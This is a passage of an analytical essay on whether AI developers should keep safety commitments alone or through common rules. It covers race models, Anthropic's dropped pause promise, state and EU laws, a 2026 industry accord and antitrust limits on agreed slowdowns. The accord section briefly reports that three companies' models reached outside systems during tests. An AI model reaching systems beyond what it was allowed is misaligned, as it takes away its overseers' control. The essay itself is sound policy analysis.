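| Restrained lab's spending on research | Rivals' spending | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if all three did the same | Restrained lab's chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
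| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

A lab that slows down alone achieves less than a third of what all three labs could achieve together, but it still makes catastrophe less likely. If winning is worth much more than merely surviving, its rivals also slow down a little, because they have less to fear from a lab that is far behind. If winning is worth less than that, a small slowdown by one lab makes its rivals speed up.

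A lab that spends 10% on research lowers the risk by 7 points and its own chance of the prize by about 14. If it would have used a winning position to bring about a common limit on speed, which removes 69 points of risk in Gan's model, the lost chance of winning forgoes at most 14% of 69, or just under 10 points of risk reduction. Staying in the race would then do more good than slowing down only if this lab's leadership made a common limit over 70 percentage points more likely than a rival's would. The calculation is crude, not least because a limit agreed after somebody has won might come too late, but it gives a rough idea of how confident a developer must be in its own influence to justify racing in this way.

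In Gan's model, each lab contributes its own share of the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume instead that the danger depends only on how far the more advanced of two firms has moved beyond what is safe, and that safety improves at a fixed rate. The firms care only about profit, but a disaster would end the profits of both. When the danger is low, they race. When it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

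Suppose that two firms' profits grow by 20% a year when both race, and that safety improves half as fast as the firms can. If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow by 10% a year instead. Both are then better off holding back if racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above roughly 10%.

In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium with restraint, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of what is safe and then waits out of self-interest, even though its rival is racing to catch up. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead resembles this, though on this model a sensible company might do the same without having promised. A firm that is behind gains nothing by pausing, because its pause leaves the frontier where it was.

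How much one developer's restraint achieves therefore depends on the kind of danger. Each developer's models add to the risk of accidents, so a developer that trains its models carefully removes one possible source of disaster whatever others do. But someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the least guarded model that is good enough, so one company's filters achieve little if an equally capable model has none. Oddly, Anthropic's policy commits the company to strong filters against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but to delaying development only under certain conditions. The filters were affordable, though, and a company may reasonably care whether its own model helped the attacker.

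Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about secrecy. They find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities is dangerous because each team chooses once and can't respond to what the others do. Real developers respond to each other every few weeks, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect. It supports practices such as Anthropic's risk reports, which cover unreleased models.

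All of these models leave out the safety research that a careful developer might share with its rivals. Gan fixes how much each lab spends on safety, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at the same rate whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two players such as the United States and China, also treats the rate of learning about safety as given and equal for both. We therefore cannot use these models to judge whether Anthropic is right that falling behind would deprive the world of valuable research.

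*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence on whether real people respond to a rival's restraint. It analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or move one and a half steps and earn more, at a growing risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but neither prediction held.

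The researchers also found that the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it, and that players who were behind tended to choose it more often. They had not planned these comparisons, so someone should repeat them before anyone relies on the results. If the results hold up, a careful player can make an opponent more careful, but will find it harder to stay careful after falling behind.

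### The case against persisting alone

Anthropic gave the best-known argument against unilateral restraint when it withdrew its promise to pause. It rests on four claims:

1. The total risk depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one of them pauses, the others will carry on.
3. The one that pauses will lose its influence and its ability to do safety research.
4. That influence and research would have reduced the risk by more than the pause does.

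It follows that a developer that pauses alone makes the world less safe. This conclusion depends on the claim about influence and research. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on controlling the pace of AI, accepts the other three claims and concludes only that a company that paused alone could lose its place "while the world is no safer", which would make the pause wasteful but not harmful.

Total risk depends on every developer, but one that accounts for a third of it can still reduce that third when its rivals do not follow, as Gan's calculations illustrate.

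Rivals would probably carry on, but they might not do so at the same speed. They may slow down a little when they have less competition, and they may be more careful if they believe the restrained developer is serious about its restraint. But a rival could also speed up to take the customers the developer leaves behind. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay gives the world only two to three extra days. This suggests that, for short pauses, rivals' responses matter less than the amount of work going on elsewhere.

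How much influence a developer loses depends on how far it falls behind. Anthropic delayed its next model without any obvious harm to its standing, and Ai2 still publishes research that others use although it is far from the frontier. A developer that fell a year behind might be unable to do safety research that requires the most capable models, and might be left out when governments consult the leading companies. This danger is real for an indefinite pause but slight for a pause of a few weeks, so it is a poor reason to refuse a short pause.

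The claim that the company's influence and research outweigh its restraint is the hardest to check, and Anthropic has published no estimate to support it. Checking it would require knowing what the research achieves, whether others would have done it anyway, and how much faster the field moves because one more company is competing at the front. Amodei himself says that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

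The reasoning can also excuse too much. Almost every precaution puts a developer at some disadvantage, and there will almost always be a rival that does without it. A developer could use the same four claims to justify shortening its tests or no longer publishing its results, and nothing in the argument sets a limit. If three equally careful companies each reason that pausing alone would let the other two get ahead, none of them will pause, although all three would have liked to. Each can then cite the other two's failure to pause as proof that it was right.

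The company that makes the argument also profits from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to promises it later dropped. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, which would make any long pause very expensive.

Because the company benefits from this argument, outsiders should ask for more than its word, though the argument may still be sound. A developer could say in advance which precautions it will keep even if every rival drops them, and what it intends to do with its lead. It could also let someone with no stake in the company judge whether its rivals' conduct justifies an exception. Anthropic has partly done the first with its short list of unconditional promises, but it still judges its rivals' conduct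 itself.

### Do others follow?

Anthropic also has a positive argument for setting an example, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals adopt it because they want to compete for the same recruits and customers. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

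This mechanism is plausible, because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. But Amodei is describing his own company's success, and there are no figures from its rivals to confirm it. The mechanism can also work only for practices that candidates know about, which favours a published policy over careful testing that nobody sees. Competition for recruits might even make other companies less careful, because if the researchers who care most about safety gather at one developer, its rivals have fewer people to argue for precautions.

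Customers could have a similar effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which the businesses that use an AI model bear the costs when it goes wrong, so they have a reason to pay its developer for a safer one. They can also do the extra safety training themselves. But because they pay to reduce their own losses in either case, they have little reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

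The safety framework is the clearest case of possible copying. Anthropic says its September 2023 policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within a few months, and that some companies also built filters like its own against biological weapons. OpenAI released its first framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This order is consistent with Anthropic's account, and so is the content, since all three frameworks link dangerous capabilities to stronger safeguards.

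However, governments were also asking developers for safety policies, so developers that published them may not have been copying a rival. The British government asked leading developers to publish theirs before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks, a few days after Google DeepMind released its own. The study of Eurovision has the same difficulty, because countries that switched to English as soon as the rules allowed it may have been responding to the rule change rather than to each other.

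Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but they do not say how they know. Drafts of the later frameworks, or the recollections of the people who wrote them, would be good evidence. So would a costly practice that spread even though no government had requested it. Several governments now require frameworks by law, so further adoption will be weak evidence that companies follow one another's example. Anthropic probably influenced the form these policies took, but it is less clear that its rivals would have published nothing without its example.

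The exceptions seem to have spread too. Six months after Anthropic added its escape clause, OpenAI adopted a similar one. If other companies copy Anthropic's precautions, they may also copy its decisions to drop them. This is a good reason for an influential developer to persist, especially one that believes it has influence.

Amodei says that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company, because it "can pull others upward with more force". Cimpeanu and colleagues' results also suggest that developers need success to spread safety. A developer that relies on this argument has a reason to keep the practices it can maintain while staying near the front, and to drop any that would make it fall behind. The argument is stronger for publishing risk reports over many years than for a long pause.

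### What a kept promise is worth

When a developer keeps a promise to its own disadvantage, its next promise is easier to believe. In the example based on *Racing to the Precipice*, most of the benefit of one team's restraint came from the other team's belief in it. Conditional commitments also depend on trust. A promise by Anthropic to match its rivals' safeguards gives a rival a reason to strengthen its own only if the rival expects Anthropic to follow.

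*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025) describes an early test of whether a developer keeps its commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. It revised the promise in 2024, and in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards but without the full definition originally promised. Lovely asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has a defined process for changing its policy and is rigorous about it. Lovely also quotes a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company, who said in early 2024 that voluntary approaches work until AI comes close to human level and competitive pressure takes over.

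A company may, however, do more harm by keeping a bad promise than by breaking it. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that he expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". The image comes from Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. It worked because his crew held the ropes and had orders to ignore him. A company gets much less from binding itself if its own board can undo the commitment.

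A developer that wants to be believed has reason to make fewer promises as well as to keep them. Rivals can rely on a developer that promises only what it would do under severe pressure, and then does it. Anthropic promised an open-ended pause and withdrew the promise before its first test, which made it harder for the next developer that promises a pause to be believed.

### Diversity as insurance

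If all developers use the same methods, they can all make the same mistake at once, so a developer that does things differently may be useful even if its methods are no better. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) simulated scientists who choose between two methods, see one another's results and drop the method that looks worse. A run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman's groups did better when their members saw fewer of the others' results or started with strong opinions, but worse when both were true, because some scientists stuck with the inferior method for too long.

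Zollman's model of stubborn scientists is a good argument for having a few non-conformists. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that scientists benefit from seeing fewer of each other's results only when it is hard to tell which method is better. Safety testing may well meet this condition, since Anthropic often could not determine whether its models had passed a threshold.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can use its own judgement or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Both may prefer the algorithm, yet together they can hire worse employees than if each had used its own judgement, because the firm that chooses second no longer adds an independent opinion. Two developers that both adopt the best available safety test could lose the benefit of a second opinion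 in the same way.

Diversity in safety practices helps if one developer's discovery is enough to warn everybody, but it hurts if one undetected danger is enough for a disaster. Suppose three developers each use a test that misses a dangerous ability 10% of the time. If they use the same test and it always fails for all of them together, all three miss the danger 10% of the time. If they use equally good but independent tests, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time, but at least one misses it 27% of the time.

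Variety helps only if developers share what they find. The insurance argument therefore gives developers a reason to test in different ways and publish the results. It is a much weaker reason for them to differ in how careful they are, because the least careful developer could cause a disaster.

### A developer that wants fewer safeguards

The argument's four premises predict that a developer will persist whether or not the attribute it values is good, as with the rich developer that keeps its secrets. They apply equally to a developer that regards safeguards as censorship and can afford to lose the large customers who prefer models with them.

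We should expect a developer with fewer safeguards than its peers to persist longer than one with more, if both care equally about what sets them apart. The developer with fewer safeguards saves the money and time that testing would take, so diverging costs it less and may even leave it better off. It also gets what it wants as soon as its own model is unrestricted, whatever other companies do. Such convictions are hard to identify from outside. A low transparency score like xAI's, for example, might reflect a belief in secrecy or just a lack of interest in filling out reports.

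Firm conviction gives a developer more influence over others, but that influence does good only if the conviction is right. In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, developers that always acted safely also led others to act safely in long races where everyone would have gained from taking more risks. A few prominent developers that always acted unsafely could presumably have the opposite effect.

Advice to persist therefore has to depend on the practice's effects. The best reason to treat the two developers differently is that their mistakes have different consequences. Being too careful loses a developer revenue and makes people wait longer for useful products and perhaps new medicines, which is a serious loss, but not being careful enough may cause an irreversible disaster, most of whose victims will have had no say.

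The developer that wants fewer safeguards might answer that a world in which a few cautious companies decide what AI may do would be just as hard to undo, and that nobody agreed to that either. Settling the disagreement would require evidence about which danger is greater and how much each practice reduces it, which neither developer provides by holding out against its rivals, however long it does so.

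## What common rules do to divergent practices

Requiring a safety practice of all AI developers for 20 years and then dropping the requirement would show which of them care about it. Eurovision did roughly this with language. While the EBU's rule was in force, nearly every country sang in a national language, so nobody could tell which broadcasters would have done so anyway. When the rule ended in 1999, most of them switched to English and four largely did not.

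Suppose one broadcaster in five is committed to its own language, meaning it would keep singing in it even at some disadvantage. While the rule requires national languages, an observer who hears a song in Finnish learns nothing about whether Finland's broadcaster is committed, so the chance remains 20%. Now suppose that after the rule is dropped, committed broadcasters keep their language 90% of the time and the others 15%. Committed broadcasters that keep their language then make up 18% of all broadcasters (0.2 × 0.9), and uncommitted ones that keep it make up 12% (0.8 × 0.15). A broadcaster that still sings in its own language therefore has a 60% chance of being committed (18 out of 30).

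The rule hides how committed a broadcaster is to its language because it removes the disadvantage of diverging. A broadcaster gives up little by singing in Finnish if its rivals can't use English either. Suppose every broadcaster values its language at 1 and would gain 2 by being the only one to switch to English. Each will switch as soon as it can. Once all have switched, the gains cancel out and each is worse off by 1. Such broadcasters could sensibly vote to keep the rule and still abandon their languages the day it ended. A broadcaster that switched in 1999 therefore valued its language less than the advantage of English, but may still have valued it a good deal. France's culture minister seems to have understood this in 2008, when she asked the EBU for a rule that would bind France's rivals too.

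Several things weaken the inference. The rule never constrained the United Kingdom or Ireland in the same way, and Italy was not competing when it ended. The rule was also suspended for part of the 1970s, and an observer in 1976 would have counted many countries as committed to their own languages that switched to English 23 years later. Those countries had presumably not yet learned how well songs in English did. The rule also did not hide every country's preference, since a few revealed theirs by bending it.

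In AI, common rules are being introduced rather than lifted. Publishing a safety framework in 2023 was some evidence of a developer's priorities, but a developer that publishes its first in 2027 may be doing so only because the law requires it.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and, with each new frontier model, publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns.

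New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and also requires a published framework. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and, from 2028, will require large frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for a state.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever their developers are based. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines.

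| Law | Once voluntary practices it makes common | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks; risk summaries for new models; incident reports | How strict the framework is; whether to use outside evaluators; whether to delay |
| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks; faster incident reports | How strict the framework is; whether to delay |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits, from 2028 | Deeper outside access, such as embedded evaluators; whether to delay |
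| EU AI Act | Risk testing; a public summary of training data | Most choices of method; publishing full test results; delays the Commission does not impose |

California and New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. At its August 2026 rate of revenue, Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and 3% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's rate would be almost $2 billion. The EU can also restrict sales, which is the penalty closest to the old language rule, under which a broadcaster could not pay a fine instead of complying.

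None of the three state laws sets a level of danger at which a company must stop. A law can therefore make frameworks universal while the promise to pause, the most expensive part of the original Responsible Scaling Policy, remains as divergent as before.

### How voluntary frameworks became law

AI developers published voluntary frameworks and made promises at the Seoul summit before California made a similar promise a legal duty in SB 53. The law requires a framework to explain how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its model weights and how it handles risks from models it uses internally. A company with a serious voluntary policy already had answers to most of these questions.

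Opponents of a safety requirement can tell legislators that it is impossible to meet or would ruin the industry, but this is hard to believe when a company already meets it and is growing quickly. That is a better reason to set an example than the hope that rivals will copy it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it said the law would formalise what it and other leading developers were already doing. It also warned that, without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

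Legislators, however, adopted the less demanding practices. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. No prominent developer could point to years of successful pausing, so sceptical legislators had no example to look at.

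California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, which gives a voluntary promise some legal force. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the law did nothing to prevent it.

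### Between a lone promise and a law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

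The companies promised to do this whether or not it becomes law, and to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing, while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start". According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start and described it as an accord "that the whole industry could come to".

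Zuckerberg's description also explains the Accord's weakness. An agreement that needs everyone's signature cannot require more than the most reluctant company will accept. Outsiders also learn little from it about who is reluctant, since companies with very different records all signed. They learned more in 2025 from the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, because signing it committed companies to more. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright.

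The Accord does include something Anthropic had recently promised alone. Earlier that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had proposed three steps. Every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators, then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Accord's outside auditors are a weaker version of the first step, because an auditor can check a company's controls without having an employee's access.

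The Accord followed Amodei's essay by 17 days, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's example persuaded its rivals. As Mascellino points out, three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. They needed to reassure the public regardless of what Anthropic had promised.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Embedded evaluators do lack that backing. They can still find problems and, where their contract allows it, publish them, but they depend on the company's continued permission. A law requiring every frontier developer to admit evaluators would remove that dependence and end the disadvantage of being the only company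 to share its secrets.

By November Amodei wanted such a law and had outlined five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader power to set the pace of frontier development. The last two would cover the part of the old RSP that the state laws do not.

Other people had already proposed similar limits. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The letter referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). These employees were in much the same position as broadcasters that would vote for a language rule but would not keep entering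 songs in their own languages without one.

A national limit leaves foreign rivals free to continue. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) answer that a US limit would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms and models to steal. This is plausible for developers that follow closely behind the American ones, but the effect would matter less if a Chinese company took the lead. The same forecasters had earlier imagined international agreement coming first, but now think it may be good to start with domestic rules and extend them.

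### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Even if the leading developers would all rather go slower, American competition law makes it hard for them to agree to do so by contract instead of waiting for Congress. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, meaning they do not consider the companies' reasons.

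Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume once they can meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly they commit themselves:

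- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- If the companies sign an agreement with one another, a court may treat it as a limit on output and condemn it without hearing about safety.

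An agreement to pause works better if it includes notification, verification and consequences for cheating, because rivals will trust it more. But a plaintiff can use each of these features to prove that the agreement exists. Antitrust law thus gives developers the most freedom to pause alone, although a pause achieves least when rivals don't join it.

A safety argument may not help even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe for people outside the market, but companies would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test that.

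On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint cites no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the public response from OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as an acceptance. Amodei had written that some discussions between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk.

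The plaintiffs told the court that they do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed to act on it, so the complaint may fail. But the complaint is awkward for any developer with a conditional commitment like those in Anthropic's Appendix A, because a court could read a public promise to act if rivals do the same as an invitation to coordinate.

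The companies have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption, a request the Trump administration has dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that ask both for regulation and for permission to limit development together (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). His suspicion is reasonable, since an agreed slowdown would let today's leaders spend less while keeping their lead. But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down would ask for the same two things, so the requests are poor evidence of whether a company is sincere.

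Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and several preferred guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan, and the FTC can give advisory opinions. One expert cited a long history of industries using safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and its experts are anonymous, so their answers are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each view is.

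Guidance would make it safer to share test results or agree on how to test, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A statute would solve more of the problem. Felstead explains that if the law required every developer to stop at a given level of danger, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

Eurovision never had this difficulty, although the EBU is an association of the competing broadcasters and its language rule restricted what all of them could offer. A contest needs common rules to exist. The Supreme Court has accepted a similar point about sports leagues, so it judges their rules by the rule of reason. AI companies can sell their models without agreeing on anything, so they cannot easily use the same defence.

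### When the minimum becomes the norm

A common rule may make the least careful developers more careful and the most careful ones less so. Once every company has an audited framework, customers may stop asking which framework is best. A developer that does more than the law requires would then pay for the extra work without getting credit for it. SB 53 could even discourage ambitious promises, because a developer that writes a strict rule into its statutory framework can be fined for breaking it, while one that never made the promise cannot.

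A developer can still do more than the law demands, and a common rule may make this easier. Suppose a developer tests each model for eight weeks while its rivals test for one, so its releases are delayed by seven weeks more than theirs. If a law requires everyone to test for at least five weeks, that disadvantage falls to three. A developer that values the extra testing for its own sake would keep it, with less to lose, but one that tests for eight weeks to impress customers might cut back to five because the smaller gap would impress them less.

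The details of the law also matter. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company should not escape liability for harm just by complying. Mowshowitz agrees, though he doubts that liability alone could ensure safety. The point about liability answers the objection most directly, because a company has a financial reason to exceed the legal minimum if a court can still find it careless after it has met that minimum.

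There isn't much evidence yet on whether common rules weaken stricter practices. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause soon after SB 53 took effect, as the objection predicts, but it gave other reasons, and the promise had never been part of that law. Later in the year it accepted embedded evaluators and delayed a model, though no state required either. The next Transparency Index would be a better test. If companies such as IBM and Writer disclose less once the others have to disclose more, the minimum is weakening their practice.

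A law that requires a document with certain headings will probably work like English in Eurovision, a fixed standard that most countries met and had no reason to exceed. A law that requires developers to keep up with the best current practice could work more like danceability, where the standard kept moving. This second kind of law would give a careful developer more influence, because that developer's methods would become the next year's requirement, but it would also give rivals a reason to call those methods excessive.

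### Organisers and regulators

The EBU could change its rules when it disliked the results. According to Nunes Amaral and colleagues, the organisers want to maximise the television audience, so they need clear rules and a result that viewers can't predict. Before 1974, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom took most of the top three places. The organisers changed the voting, and later admitted many more countries and added semi-finals. The top places are now spread almost evenly. The researchers interpret these changes as a sign that the organisers were learning, as the broadcasters were.

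A regulator has no reason to want an exciting race. It would be content for the same careful company to win every year, although antitrust authorities might object. It also learns more slowly from results than the EBU, which gets viewing figures after every contest. A regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe may go years without seeing one and be unable to tell whether its rules are working or it has been lucky. It has to rely on near misses, which is a good reason for the state laws to require incident reports within days.

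The EBU could also experiment at little risk. It lifted the language rule, restored it and lifted it again, and the worst outcome was a few dull contests. A regulator that suspended a safety requirement in the same way would find out which developers had complied only because they had to, but in the meantime those developers would be releasing models without the required safety practice.
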